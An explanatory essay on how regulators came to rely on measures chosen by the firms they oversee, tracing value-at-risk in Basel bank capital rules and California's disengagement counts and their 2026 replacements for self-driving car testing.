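Bank supervisors relied on the firms they regulated even more than the EPA did, because they let large banks supply the measure. From the end of 1997, the capital a large bank had to hold against trading losses could depend on the bank's own computer model. Capital is the bank's own money, mostly from shareholders, which absorbs losses before they reach depositors. The model produced a figure called value at risk, or VaR, which banks had developed to keep track of their traders.

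VaR is the loss that a portfolio has a stated probability of not exceeding over a set period. In an example from Glasserman's *Value at Risk (A)* (1999), a portfolio with a 95% one-day VaR of $100 million has a 5% chance of losing more than that over the next day.

One common way to calculate VaR is to take the positions a bank currently holds and work out what they would have gained or lost on each of the last 500 trading days. Suppose the six worst results are losses of $40, $31, $26, $22, $19 and $18 million. Five days in 500, or 1 percent, were worse than the $18 million loss, so the one-day 99% VaR is $18 million. The sizes of those five larger losses don't affect VaR, which would still be $18 million if the worst loss had been $400 million instead of $40 million.

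### An old idea and a free data set

Holton (2002), in *History of Value-at-Risk*, traces the idea behind value-at-risk (VaR) models to capital rules that the New York Stock Exchange imposed on its members in 1922, although Jeffery, in *Taking exception*, calls the models the brainchild of J.P. Morgan's risk division in 1994. In 1952 Harry Markowitz and A. D. Roy independently published ways to calculate a portfolio's risk from how much its holdings vary and how far they move together. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) used a crude version in 1980 when it reset its capital charges for securities firms. It studied past returns and chose charges that would cover, with 95 percent confidence, the losses a troubled firm might suffer during the 30 days needed to wind it up. Firms then adapted the calculation for their own use. In 1986 Kenneth Garbade of Bankers Trust sent clients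 a more refined method for bonds, but it attracted little attention.

J.P. Morgan built its value-at-risk (VaR) system in the late 1980s. Each day its trading units e-mailed reports of how sensitive their positions were to several hundred prices and rates. From 1990 the VaR figures went to a 4:15 p.m. treasury meeting and then to the chairman. The bank demonstrated the system at a client conference in 1993, and clients asked to buy or lease it. J.P. Morgan was not a software company, so Till Guldimann, one of the system's architects, suggested publishing the method instead.

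The bank released it in October 1994 under the name RiskMetrics. According to the RiskMetrics Group's own *Return to RiskMetrics* (2001), the package consisted of a fifty-page technical document and a free data set covering roughly twenty markets. The method assumed that returns follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, so that VaR is a fixed multiple of the portfolio's standard deviation. For two positions with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and a correlation of ρ between them, the 95% VaR is

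VaR = 1.65 × √(σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂).

If two positions each have a standard deviation of $6 million, each has a VaR of $9.9 million. With a correlation of 0.2, their combined VaR is $15.3 million, less than the $19.8 million sum of their separate VaRs, because the positions will seldom both do badly on the same day.

Anyone with a textbook could have written down that formula, but the numbers to put in it were harder to get. A portfolio exposed to 300 prices and rates needs 300 standard deviations and 44,850 correlations, all of which drift as markets change. J.P. Morgan estimated such a table and updated it daily, so a small bank now needed only its own positions. Glasserman reports that many software companies soon built on the same table. Holton considers RiskMetrics no technical breakthrough, and arguably less sophisticated than Garbade's method, but it made VaR widely known when newspapers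 were full of reports of losses on derivatives. In effect, J.P. Morgan paid part of the early adopters' costs, which is how Liebowitz and Margolis expect the owner of a technology to overcome a slow start. The bank may have recovered some of the money later, as the RiskMetrics business was selling software called FourFifteen by the time the bank spun it off in 1998.

Free data did not ensure that different vendors' software produced the same results. Holton describes a 1997 study in which Chris Marshall and Michael Siegel gave eleven vendors of RiskMetrics software identical portfolios and data. The standard deviation of the vendors' results was 1 percent of the median for currency forwards but 21 percent for interest rate swaps.

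### From a formula to the banks' own models

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision is a group of bank supervisors from the main financial centres. It cannot make law, but its members are expected to write its standards into their national rules. Its 1988 accord set capital requirements for credit risk, mainly the risk that borrowers fail to repay, and did not cover losses from changes in market prices.

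In April 1993 the Committee proposed to fill that gap with a formula. A bank would multiply each class of holding by a fixed percentage and add up the results, with some allowance for positions that hedged each other but none for diversification. The banks called this a step backwards. The Basel Committee's *An Internal Model-Based Approach to Market Risk Capital Requirements* (1995) records their complaints that the formula gave them no reason to improve their risk management, did too little to reward diversification and would force them to measure the same risk in two different ways. Yet VaR was far from universal among banks. In a 1993 survey cited by Holton, 30 percent of 80 derivatives dealers used it to support their trading limits and another 10 percent planned to.

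In the second half of 1994 the Committee tested the banks' models by asking fifteen banks to calculate the ten-day 99% VaR of the same made-up portfolio of about 350 positions, as of the same date. The answers differed widely. After the Committee allowed for misread positions and different treatments of options, slightly over half of the answers were fairly close together. Some banks had estimated volatility from a few months of prices and others from several years, and they also combined different kinds of risk in different ways.

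This tested whether the models agreed with each other. It could not show whether any of them was right, because nobody waited to see how much the portfolio would lose. The Committee found the results reassuring enough to propose in April 1995 that banks could use their own models, within limits and with their supervisor's approval. It adopted the amendment in January 1996.

| Choice | Banks' practice | 1996 rule | Committee's reason |
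|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence level | 90% to 99% | 99% | A common, fairly cautious level |
| Holding period | Often one day | Ten trading days | A bank may be unable to sell quickly |
| Price history | A few months to several years | At least one year | To narrow the gap between banks |
| Multiplier | Varied | At least 3 | To cover what the models miss |

The required capital on any day was the larger of the previous day's VaR and the average VaR of the last 60 trading days times the multiplier. Banks could convert a one-day VaR to a ten-day VaR by multiplying it by the square root of ten, about 3.16. A bank whose one-day VaR stayed at $18 million would have a ten-day VaR of about $57 million and, with a multiplier of three, would need about $171 million of capital.

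The one-year minimum turned out to be a weak point. Darryll Hendricks and Beverley Hirtle, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, explain in GlobalCapital's *Market Risk Capital* that supervisors chose it mainly so that banks with similar risks would face similar charges, not because they judged it the most accurate period. The Committee knew that a short history could produce a very low figure after a long calm. In 1995 it floated a requirement to calculate VaR over both a longer and a shorter period and use the higher result, but dropped the idea in 1996 because it thought the costs generally outweighed the benefits. A second, shorter window would have reacted sooner when markets turned, but the estimate still would not have reflected a crisis if neither window contained one.

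### The argument over the multiplier

The banks liked the use of models, but American Banker's *Basel Committee to Grapple With Market Risk at Meeting* describes them as extremely critical of the multiplication by three. Some told the Committee that their models were precise enough to need no multiplier. Others warned that the multiplier would remove the incentive to use a model. Three trade groups urged the US Federal Reserve to test an alternative, in which each bank would choose its own amount of capital and pay a penalty if its trading losses exceeded that amount.

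The Basel Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to Incorporate Market Risks* (1996) replies by listing what VaR models leave out. Extreme price movements are more common than a normal distribution implies, and volatility and correlations can change abruptly. Models usually measure positions at the end of the day and miss risks taken during it. They cannot adequately capture exceptional events, and many use shortcuts to value complex instruments. A bank also needs enough capital to cover losses that build up over a long bad period, which a ten-day figure does not measure.

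Hendricks and Hirtle calculate that, without a multiplier, a bank with a perfect model would expect to lose more than its required capital in one ten-day period out of a hundred, or about once every four years. Supervisors could have asked for a 99.999% VaR instead, but such losses are so rare that nobody could check the estimate. They chose the multiplier of three partly by looking at banks' trading results and stress tests, and were open about it being a rough number.

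The Committee kept the multiplier of three but relaxed another requirement. Its 1995 draft had required banks to add together their VaR for interest rates, currencies, shares and commodities, which assumed that the worst would happen in all four at once. The final version let banks use observed correlations between these markets, which generally lowers the total. The Committee also tied the multiplier to backtesting, which compares each day's VaR with the result that followed. The multiplier would rise from three to four for a bank whose losses exceeded its VaR on ten or more of 250 trading days.

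### What VaR improved

VaR improved on fixed percentages because a VaR estimate rises as volatility enters its price history, while a percentage formula gives the same charge in a quiet market as in a panic. Glasserman points out that VaR also takes account of diversification and has the same meaning for an option as for a share. Traders had previously measured each kind of risk in its own units, so nobody could add a sensitivity to the oil price to a sensitivity to the yen. With VaR, a chairman could see the risk of the whole trading operation in one figure.

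Perhaps VaR's greatest advantage is that it can be proved wrong. A bank that reports a 99% one-day VaR predicts that its losses will exceed that figure on two or three days a year, and a supervisor can count those days. Supervisors can't test a charge of 8 percent on shares this way, because it doesn't include a prediction of how often losses will exceed it.

### Two loans

Multiplying VaR by three can compensate for a figure that is too low, but not for a figure of zero. Suppose a bank makes a loan that has a 0.8 percent chance of losing 100 and otherwise loses nothing. Because the chance of a loss is below 1 percent, the loan's 99% VaR is zero. A second, independent loan of the same kind also has a VaR of zero.

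Now put them together. The chance that at least one loan fails is

1 − 0.992² = 1.59 percent.

That is more than 1 percent, so the pair has a VaR of 100, even though each position alone has a VaR of zero. If the bank made the more dangerous choice of lending the whole amount to one borrower, its VaR would return to zero, despite a 0.8 percent chance of losing 200.

Expected shortfall avoids this. It is the average loss in the worst cases, here the worst 1 percent. For a single loan, four-fifths of those cases bring a loss of 100 and the rest bring none, so expected shortfall is 80. For the pair, both loans fail with a probability of only 0.0064 percent, and the remaining 0.9936 percent of the worst cases bring a loss of 100:

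(0.0064 × 200 + 0.9936 × 100) / 1 = 100.64.

That is well below 160, the sum of the two separate figures. Lending everything to one borrower also gives 160, so expected shortfall ranks the choices correctly.

| | 99% VaR | 99% expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| One loan | 0 | 80 |
| Two independent loans | 100 | 100.64 |
| Both amounts lent to one borrower | 0 | 160 |

*Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) set out four properties that a sensible risk measure should have. One is that combining two portfolios should never create extra risk, which VaR can violate. A shorter version of the paper appeared in 1997, a year after the Basel amendment. In a talk of the same title, Heath warned that using VaR "can discourage diversification". *Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2002) presented expected shortfall as a natural replacement for VaR.

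The loans are an extreme case, and VaR usually works well for ordinary portfolios of shares and currencies. But bonds and credit derivatives often resemble the loans, with a small, steady income and a slight chance of a very large loss. A trader constrained by a VaR limit had a reason to prefer them.

### The counts of 2007 and 2008

For years the banks' VaR figures looked too cautious, if anything. UBS had reported no loss beyond its VaR since 1998 when the market for US mortgage securities began to collapse in the summer of 2007. The table shows the number of exceptions, or days on which losses exceeded VaR. The third-quarter counts come from Risk.net's *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season*, and Deutsche Bank's come from a risk report hosted by UC Irvine (2019).

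| Bank | Period | VaR level | Exceptions | Expected from a sound model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBS | Third quarter 2007 | 99% | 16 | Fewer than 1 |
| Credit Suisse | Third quarter 2007 | 99% | 7 | Fewer than 1 |
| Bear Stearns | Third quarter 2007 | 95% | 10 | About 3 |
| Goldman Sachs | Third quarter 2007 | 95% | 5 | About 3 |
| Lehman Brothers | Third quarter 2007 | 95% | 3 | About 3 |
| Deutsche Bank | 2007 | 99% | 12 | 2 or 3 |
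| Deutsche Bank | 2008 | 99% | 35 | 2 or 3 |

Merrill Lynch admitted that VaR had "significantly underestimated actual losses". Jorion puts UBS's losses on mortgage securities in 2007 alone at $19 billion. But exception counts were a poor guide to which bank was in danger. Lehman's count was about what a sound model would be expected to produce, and Lehman went bankrupt in September 2008. Risk.net's *Exceptions to the rule* likewise concludes that exceptions could not predict which banks would fail.

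In *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, Federal Reserve economists O'Brien and Szerszen (2014) examined daily records from five large US banks, which they did not name. Before June 2007, losses almost never exceeded the banks' 99% VaR. During the crisis, they exceeded it on 2.7 to 10 percent of days, against an expected 1 percent. Over the whole period, the rate was statistically indistinguishable from 1 percent at all but one of the banks, but nearly all of these losses came during the crisis, when the banks most needed the capital.

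Much of the trouble came from the price histories the banks used. These covered one to five years, about three on average, so calm years still dominated the estimates well after the crisis had begun. When O'Brien and Szerszen used a statistical method that gave recent volatility more weight, exceptions were fewer and did not cluster. They also estimated expected shortfall, which proved too low in the crisis, so a better measure would not have been enough if it was still calibrated on mostly calm years.

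This makes it hard to say how much damage the choice of VaR did. In Liebowitz and Margolis's terms, the loss may have been avoidable after 1999, when people knew of the flaw, but there is no good estimate of how much an earlier switch would have saved. The simpler failure was relying on a calm price history, a danger the Committee had recognised before it adopted the rule.

### The stopgap of 2009 and the slow switch

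In July 2009 the Committee kept VaR and added a second calculation, stressed VaR. A bank calculates VaR for its current positions using data from a twelve-month period in which they would have lost heavily, such as 2008, and holds capital for the result on top of the usual charge. If the bank with a one-day VaR of $18 million has a stressed VaR of $45 million, its requirement rises from $171 million to about $598 million. The Committee also introduced a separate charge for defaults and credit downgrades, which ten-day models had largely missed. Supervisors could make these changes fairly quickly because banks could reuse their existing models.

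The Committee proposed replacing VaR with expected shortfall in May 2012, published the new standard in January 2016 and revised it in 2019. Banks with approved models must average their losses in the worst 2.5 percent of outcomes, using data from a period of stress. For a normal distribution, this average is 2.34 standard deviations, almost the same as the 2.33 for a 99 percent VaR, so the change matters mostly for portfolios with unusually large rare losses. Banks must also now assume that they cannot sell their positions for 10 to 120 days, depending on the market.

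The new standard also requires better data. A bank can include a price or rate in its main model only if it shows that enough real transactions or firm quotes support it, normally at least 24 in a year. Few banks see that many on their own for thinly traded assets, so banks have a reason to pool records or buy them from a data company. Supervisors still check the models by counting losses beyond VaR, because expected shortfall is harder to backtest.

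The Committee first asked countries to apply the standard from 2019, then moved the date to 2022 and, when the pandemic began, to 2023. Canada and Japan had introduced it by the spring of 2024. The European Union has written it into law but has twice postponed using it to set banks' capital requirements, most recently to January 2027, partly so that its banks would not face the new requirements before their American competitors did. The United Kingdom chose January 2027 for the standard formula and January 2028 for banks' own models.

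US regulators proposed their version in July 2023 as part of a wider increase in capital requirements. Large banks campaigned against it, and in September 2024 the Federal Reserve said it would rewrite the proposal. American banks have remained under a rule that took effect in 2013 and combines VaR with stressed VaR.

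## 2012 to 2026: counting disengagements of self-driving cars

From 2014 to 2026, California required companies testing self-driving cars to report disengagements, the events in which the car or its test driver switched off the automated system because of a failure or for safety. Unlike the banks, which had wanted supervisors to adopt the risk measure they already used, Google had tried to keep this measure out of the rules. Google was the leading early operator and soon had most of the test cars, and it warned officials that the figure would mislead them. The warning was largely correct, although Google also had commercial reasons to keep its records private.

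### How the count got into the rules

A 2012 California law let companies test self-driving cars on public roads. The law also required the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to write regulations for their safe operation, according to the DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2017). The DMV mostly licensed drivers and registered cars. By 2014 Google's cars had covered more than 700,000 miles, so Google held most of the useful records.

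Google had already had a large say in how another state judged its cars. It chose the route and the road and weather conditions for its licence test in Nevada in May 2012, according to e-mails and driving logs that the journalist Mark Harris obtained through public records requests (Knight Science Journalism, 2014). Nevada issued the licence even though the car went into manual mode twice during the test. In one case, the car stopped at a street partly blocked by construction, and the Google engineer in the driver's seat had to take over.

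California's DMV held two workshops in 2013 and published draft rules that November. The final rules took effect on 16 September 2014, according to The IT Law Wiki. Associated Press' *Self-driving cars now need a permit in California* (2014) reports that three companies received permits for 29 vehicles that day. Testers had to log when and why the automated system was switched off. By June 2015, eight companies had permission to test 82 cars, 53 of them Google's, according to an Associated Press story reprinted by Consumer Watchdog.

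Ron Medford, the safety director of Google's project, had written to the DMV to oppose the log. Jalopnik's *Google Wanted To Keep Secrets About Its Self-Driving Cars* quotes his claim that the data "does not provide an effective barometer of vehicle safety", because most disengagements during testing happened for harmless reasons. He expected the number of disengagements to rise as engineers added features, and warned that test drivers might feel pressure to intervene less if people treated disengagements as penalties. He also objected that the reports would reveal confidential information and that the DMV lacked the engineers to interpret them. He proposed that companies report only accidents in autonomous mode.

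It is unclear how much support Google had. Jalopnik reports that Chrysler, General Motors, Volkswagen and Mercedes-Benz also questioned parts of the reporting rules, but Carscoops reports that all four agreed to share everything. Both articles rely on the same Quartz report.

The DMV kept the requirement but limited it to disengagements connected with safety, according to The Truth About Cars' *Google Wanted Autonomous Vehicle Driver Interventions Kept Quiet* (2014), which adds that the agency wanted the data to help decide how to test self-driving cars in future. Under the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, a disengagement counts when a failure of the technology is detected or when safe operation "requires" the test driver to take immediate control. A company therefore had to judge whether each intervention had been necessary.

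### What Google left out and what it counted

Google's first report covered 424,331 miles of driving on public roads up to late 2015. Its cars went in and out of autonomous mode many thousands of times a year, but Google considered nearly all of those changes routine and reported 341 disengagements. In 272 of them, the system detected a fault and handed control to the driver. In the other 69, the driver decided to intervene.

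Google used a simulator to work out what the car would have done if the driver had not intervened. The Guardian's *Google Reports Self-Driving Car Mistakes* explains that in 13 of the 69 cases the simulated car hit something. In the other 56 it probably would not have hit anything, but Google reported them because the same behaviour could cause a crash elsewhere. Some of those cases involved traffic lights or failures to yield to pedestrians.

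The 13 simulated contacts were probably the most informative part of the report, because a simulated crash is a much closer proxy for a real one than a driver's decision to take the wheel. 4brad's *Google releases detailed intervention rates* quotes the project's head, Chris Urmson, who said that eight of the contacts came in about 53,000 miles during the last months of 2014 and only five in about 370,000 miles during 2015. The rate fell from one in 6,600 miles to one in 74,000. The counts are small, though, and two of the contacts were with traffic cones. Nobody outside Google could repeat the calculation, since it depended on the company's own simulator.

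Other companies published figures that looked far worse. The table combines the first reports with those for 2016, by which time Google's project had become a separate company, Waymo.

| Company and period | Miles | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, first report | 424,331 | 341 | 0.8 |
| Nissan, first report | 1,485 | 106 | 71 |
| Waymo, 2016 | 635,868 | 124 | 0.2 |
| Eight other companies, 2016 | Under 34,000 | 2,454 | Over 70 |

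Nissan's figures come from another press report on Consumer Watchdog's website, and the 2016 figures come from IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*. If the figures are taken at face value, Waymo's cars needed help less than 1/300 as often as its competitors' cars in 2016. Waymo was ahead, but the size of its lead can't be judged from the table, because some companies were trying out new prototypes while others were refining mature ones. None of the 2,578 disengagements in 2016 ended in an accident.

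### Why fewer disengagements may not mean safer cars

Suppose a test car meets h doubtful situations in every 1,000 miles, and its driver takes over in a fraction q of them. When the driver leaves the car to cope, it crashes in a fraction c. Then, per 1,000 miles,

disengagements = h × q, and crashes = h × (1 − q) × c.

If a company's cars meet 20 doubtful situations, the driver takes over in 90 percent of them, and the car crashes in one of every ten it handles alone, the company reports 18 disengagements and can expect 0.2 crashes. If managers then press drivers to intervene only half the time, disengagements fall to 10, a 44 percent improvement in the company's record, but expected crashes rise fivefold to 1. The real increase in danger should be smaller, because a skilled driver would skip the least worrying interventions first, but disengagements can still fall while crashes rise. This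 is the pressure Medford had described, and it is an example of Goodhart's law.

Route difficulty has a similar effect because it changes h. Moving the same car from city streets to an empty suburb might cut h from 20 to 2, and disengagements would fall by 90% with no change to the software. Urmson told The Guardian that Google was "pushing them into more challenging situations", so its figures could look worse for a while even as the cars improved. A company could also keep its hardest tests out of the count by running them on private roads, in other states or in simulation, which the DMV's rule did not cover.

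Engineers could still learn a great deal from disengagements, because companies had to describe the cause of each one. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes a crash in October 2021 in which a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign. Small rounding errors had led the system to calculate that the car was in the wrong place. The system shut itself down, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. The problem was adding up disengagements caused by rounding errors, nervous drivers and red lights as if they were the same thing.

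The DMV eventually took a similar view. When it released the last annual reports, it said they were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies" (California DMV, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test*, 2026). Yet it had published them every year for every company, in a form that let anyone divide disengagements by miles, and investors and reporters had few other public figures. Fortune (2016) wrote that Google's report gave "a clearer picture of how dependable Google’s software is". The campaign group Consumer Watchdog used the same report to argue for keeping a human driver in every car, in *Bikes, Pedestrians, Other Cars and Tree Branches Among Real-Road Scenarios Robot Cars*.

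Waymo (2016) also used the measure, reporting a 75 percent fall in its disengagement rate two years after Medford had written that the number was not a barometer of safety. Kyle Vogt, a founder of the rival company Cruise, called the measure a myth in a 2020 blog post. Companies may reasonably doubt a measure and still publish a good result on it, but doing so gives a weak measure more authority than its critics intended.

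The count also covered less of the driving as the technology advanced. In 2018 the DMV began to allow cars without a driver on board, and it extended the definition of a disengagement to include moments when safety required someone to deactivate the system. There were fewer occasions to do so with nobody at the wheel. Companies did not have to report disengagements from public services run under a deployment permit. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the State Assembly's briefing. All the companies with testing permits drove about 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025. By then the state's best-known safety figure covered mainly test driving and left out the fleet that the public was riding in and driving around.

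### What San Francisco saw

San Francisco's main complaint was about cars that stopped. In January 2023, its county transportation authority urged the state's Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid passenger services, to reject Waymo's plan to operate commercially across the city. The authority's letter, which the State Assembly quotes, listed emergency calls about cars that blocked traffic or drove erratically. Some cars had stood in a traffic lane for several minutes and others for hours. The authority also included incidents from social media and the press because it had no better source.

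The reports clustered downtown and on streets with buses, bicycle lanes or many serious crashes. The last group makes up 12 percent of San Francisco's streets and accounts for more than 68 percent of its severe and fatal crashes. The reports are useful evidence of where the stops caused trouble, but they cannot give a rate of stops per mile, because nobody outside the companies knew how many miles the cars had driven on each street. People were also more likely to report a stopped car downtown. The authority believed that most stops were never reported to it, since many happened late at night when few people were around to notice.

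In August 2023 the commission allowed Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, to run paid rides at any hour. Within days Cruise's cars had stalled at intersections and blocked emergency crews, and one had collided with a fire engine. The DMV's only formal options were to suspend or revoke a permit, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet.

On 2 October a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, threw the victim into the path of a Cruise car and drove away. The Cruise car hit the pedestrian and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged the person 20 feet. Moving out of traffic is usually the right thing to do after a crash, but here it was a terrible mistake. The car's automated system stayed on while it made that mistake, so there was no disengagement.

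The DMV withdrew Cruise's permits after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash by pausing the video before the dragging. Officials had depended on Cruise to show them that part of the recording, which was the most important. Cruise never got its driverless permits back, and General Motors later stopped funding the service.

Waymo sued the DMV in January 2022 to stop it from publicly disclosing records that Waymo considered trade secrets, and a Sacramento court ruled for the company the next month, according to The Next Web's *Court allows Waymo to keep ‘incident’ data under wraps* (2022).

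### The replacement of April 2026

California stopped requiring disengagement reports under new rules that took effect on 28 April 2026, 20 months after the first informal draft. The DMV's formal draft of April 2025 had still included the reports. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the DMV explains that the industry was "collectively opposed" to expanding them. Companies argued that disengagements often happened for routine reasons and had a weaker connection with safety than other measures. The DMV agreed, accepting the argument Medford had made in his letter twelve years earlier.

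This change was much easier than replacing an exhaust test or a bank capital rule. One state agency owned the measure, companies needed no special laboratory for it, and no legal limit depended on it. The companies that reported it also wanted it gone. Dropping the count meant losing a historical series, but the DMV had already said that nobody should use it for comparisons.

Its replacements depend on the type of permit, as the California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out:

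| Measure | Testing with a driver | Driverless testing | Public service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Miles driven | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly |
| System failures | Monthly | No | Quarterly, if a person must be ready to take over |
| Immobilisations | No | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Hard braking | Monthly | Monthly | No |

Monthly reports were due from 26 August 2026, and the first quarterly reports by 30 September. The last column shows the biggest gain, because the DMV now receives regular figures on incidents and miles from fleets that carry the public.

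A system failure is a malfunction that prevents the automated system from reliably doing its part of the driving. Companies report a failure when a test driver takes over in response to it. The DMV adopted this measure at commenters' suggestion and prefers it because it leaves out precautionary interventions. The DMV writes that the old reports covered "any deactivation of autonomous mode". That description is broader than the old definition, which covered only failures and interventions that safety required, though some companies may have reported more than they had to.

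The new measure could also leave out useful cases in which the driver, not the system, notices the danger, as happened in Google's 13 simulated contacts. If software misjudges a gap in traffic while every component works as designed, a company might conclude that nothing malfunctioned. The regulation includes cases in which the system's performance is "degraded or inhibited", but the company first decides whether a case qualifies, much as it did with the word "requires" in 2014.

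Reports of immobilisations address San Francisco's complaint more directly. A driverless car counts as immobilised when it stops in a traffic lane, cannot continue, and needs someone to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely. The company must report how long the car stood there, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stopped on railway tracks, and whether several of the company's cars stopped at once.

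Even so, the definition may miss some of the worst disruption so far. On 20 December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic signals in San Francisco, and Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. City dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. The State Assembly's briefing says that the cars eventually completed their trips and returned to their depot. A car that waits in a junction for half an hour and then drives off without anyone taking control seems not to qualify as immobilised under the rule, though a simple count of stops longer than two minutes would include it.

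### Which hard stops count

The braking measure is defined more exactly. A company testing cars must report an event if the car slows at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, loses at least 3 metres per second of speed, and is on a road with a posted limit of 35 mph or more. Slowing at 5 metres per second squared means losing about 11 mph every second. That is about half the acceleration of gravity and more than three times the hardest braking in the LA-4 exhaust test.

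The conditions interact. At 5 metres per second squared, half a second of braking removes only 2.5 metres per second, so a car braking just above that rate must keep going for nearly 0.6 seconds before the event counts. From 6 metres per second squared upwards, the half-second is the condition that matters. A few examples, each with a constant rate of braking:

| Braking rate | Duration | Speed lost | Posted limit | Reported? |
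|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 m/s² | 0.5 s | 2.75 m/s | 40 mph | No, too little speed lost |
| 8 m/s² | 0.4 s | 3.2 m/s | 40 mph | No, too brief |
| 6 m/s² | 0.6 s | 3.6 m/s | 35 mph | Yes |
| 8 m/s² | 1.4 s | 11.2 m/s | 25 mph | No, limit too low |

The last row shows a car making an emergency stop from 25 mph. The car loses nearly four times as much speed as the rule requires, but no company has to report the stop. California's default speed limit in residential and business districts is 25 mph, and most San Francisco streets have that limit or a lower one. The measure therefore excludes most driving past homes, shops and schools, where a car is especially likely to brake for a child or a cyclist.

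The DMV added the speed limit after companies commented on the draft. It argued that unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision on faster roads, and it feared that a wider rule would collect harmless or even skilful stops and mislead the public. Both points make sense if the concern is rear-end crashes, which made up 58 percent of the self-driving car collisions reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022, according to a study that the State Assembly cites. But hard braking on a quiet street could point to a different problem, such as a car that detects pedestrians late, and the state will not routinely collect that information. It also will not get braking reports from public services on any road, so the largest fleet is again exempt for most of its driving.

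### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Crashes measure harm much more directly than braking or disengagements do, and once a fleet has driven enough miles, researchers can compare its crashes with those of human drivers. Waymo has done this in a series of papers. One, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, covered 56.7 million miles driven without anyone at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025.

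The researchers took Waymo's crashes from the reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator. For human drivers, they used police records and estimates of distance driven in the same areas. Their two main adjustments were to raise the human rate for injury crashes, because police never hear about many minor ones, and to weight the human figures towards the parts of each city where Waymo drives most.

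| Type of crash | Waymo's rate compared with the human estimate |
|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 85% lower |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 92% lower |
| Injury to a cyclist | 82% lower |
| Injury to a motorcyclist | 82% lower |
| Injury in a collision between vehicles at an intersection | 96% lower |

The 95 percent confidence interval for intersections ran from 87 to 99 percent, so that result is very unlikely to be due to chance. Serious injuries are rarer, so their estimate is less certain. Waymo has since updated the comparison on its website to cover 127 million miles, up to September 2025, and put the reduction in serious-injury crashes at about 90 percent.

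Insurance records also show large differences. The reinsurance company Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims over 25.3 million of Waymo's miles with claims against human drivers. It found 88 percent fewer claims for property damage and 92 percent fewer for injuries. Crash counts include crashes in which other drivers hit Waymo's cars. Liability claims help correct for this because they depend partly on fault.

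Critics object that the human average is a low standard for a new self-driving car, because it includes drunk drivers and old cars without automatic braking. This objection matters more for judging whether Waymo drives as well as a careful person in a modern car than for estimating how a city's injuries would change if Waymo's trips replaced ordinary ones. Some critics also question the adjustment for unreported crashes, which rests on national estimates. That adjustment explains little of the difference in serious injuries, since police hear about most of those.

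Deaths are harder to judge. Philip Koopman, who studies vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, has long argued that fleets have driven too little to compare fatal crashes. The arithmetic supports him for the 2025 paper. Americans die on the roads at a rate of about 1.26 per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to have about 0.7 deaths in 56.7 million miles. A fleet that had none would have shown very little. To conclude with 95 percent confidence that its rate was below the national one, it would need to drive n miles without a death, where

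e^(−1.26 n / 100,000,000) = 0.05,

which gives about 238 million miles. One death would push the figure considerably higher. The national rate also includes motorways and country roads, so it is a rough standard for a city taxi.

Waymo's comparison is a better safety measure than the disengagement count, and part of it can be checked because crash reports go to a federal agency. But Waymo, the leading operator, chose the outcomes and the human benchmark and supplied the mileage figures. California's new reports should give the DMV its own figure for miles driven in the state. The comparison also covers only crashes, so repeatedly blocking ambulances would not lower a fleet's score.

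### The UN regulations of June 2026

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body in which governments agree common rules for vehicles, decided against a fixed pass mark, although a regulator could now base one on a crash rate of this kind. In June 2026 it adopted two regulations on automated driving, one for countries that approve vehicles before sale and another that also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Session records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* describe the drafts as relying more on safety management, the safety case and in-service reporting than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

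A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A manufacturer might claim that its car yields to pedestrians at night. It would then argue that certain tests cover the important situations, such as rain, glare and dark clothing, and supply the results. The use matters as much as the car, so the manufacturer must also define the roads, weather and speeds for which it makes the claim. (AI developers have begun to write safety cases for their models as well.)

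Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's account of the draft for the second group of countries, notes that the draft sets no quantitative performance requirements. One provision for the automated driving system (ADS) is that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". Manufacturers support their case with simulation, track tests and road tests, and authorities can audit the evidence or demand more. Once the cars are on the road, manufacturers must monitor them and investigate and report safety problems. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* adds that the system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver.

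California's 2026 rules also require a safety case, but in a lighter form. After companies objected to the volume of material, the DMV agreed to accept a comprehensive description of the case and how the evidence supports it, rather than all of the evidence. It also dropped a plan to make companies report important changes to the case within ten business days. The DMV can request more information and consult outside experts, so the quality of its review depends largely on whether it knows what to ask.

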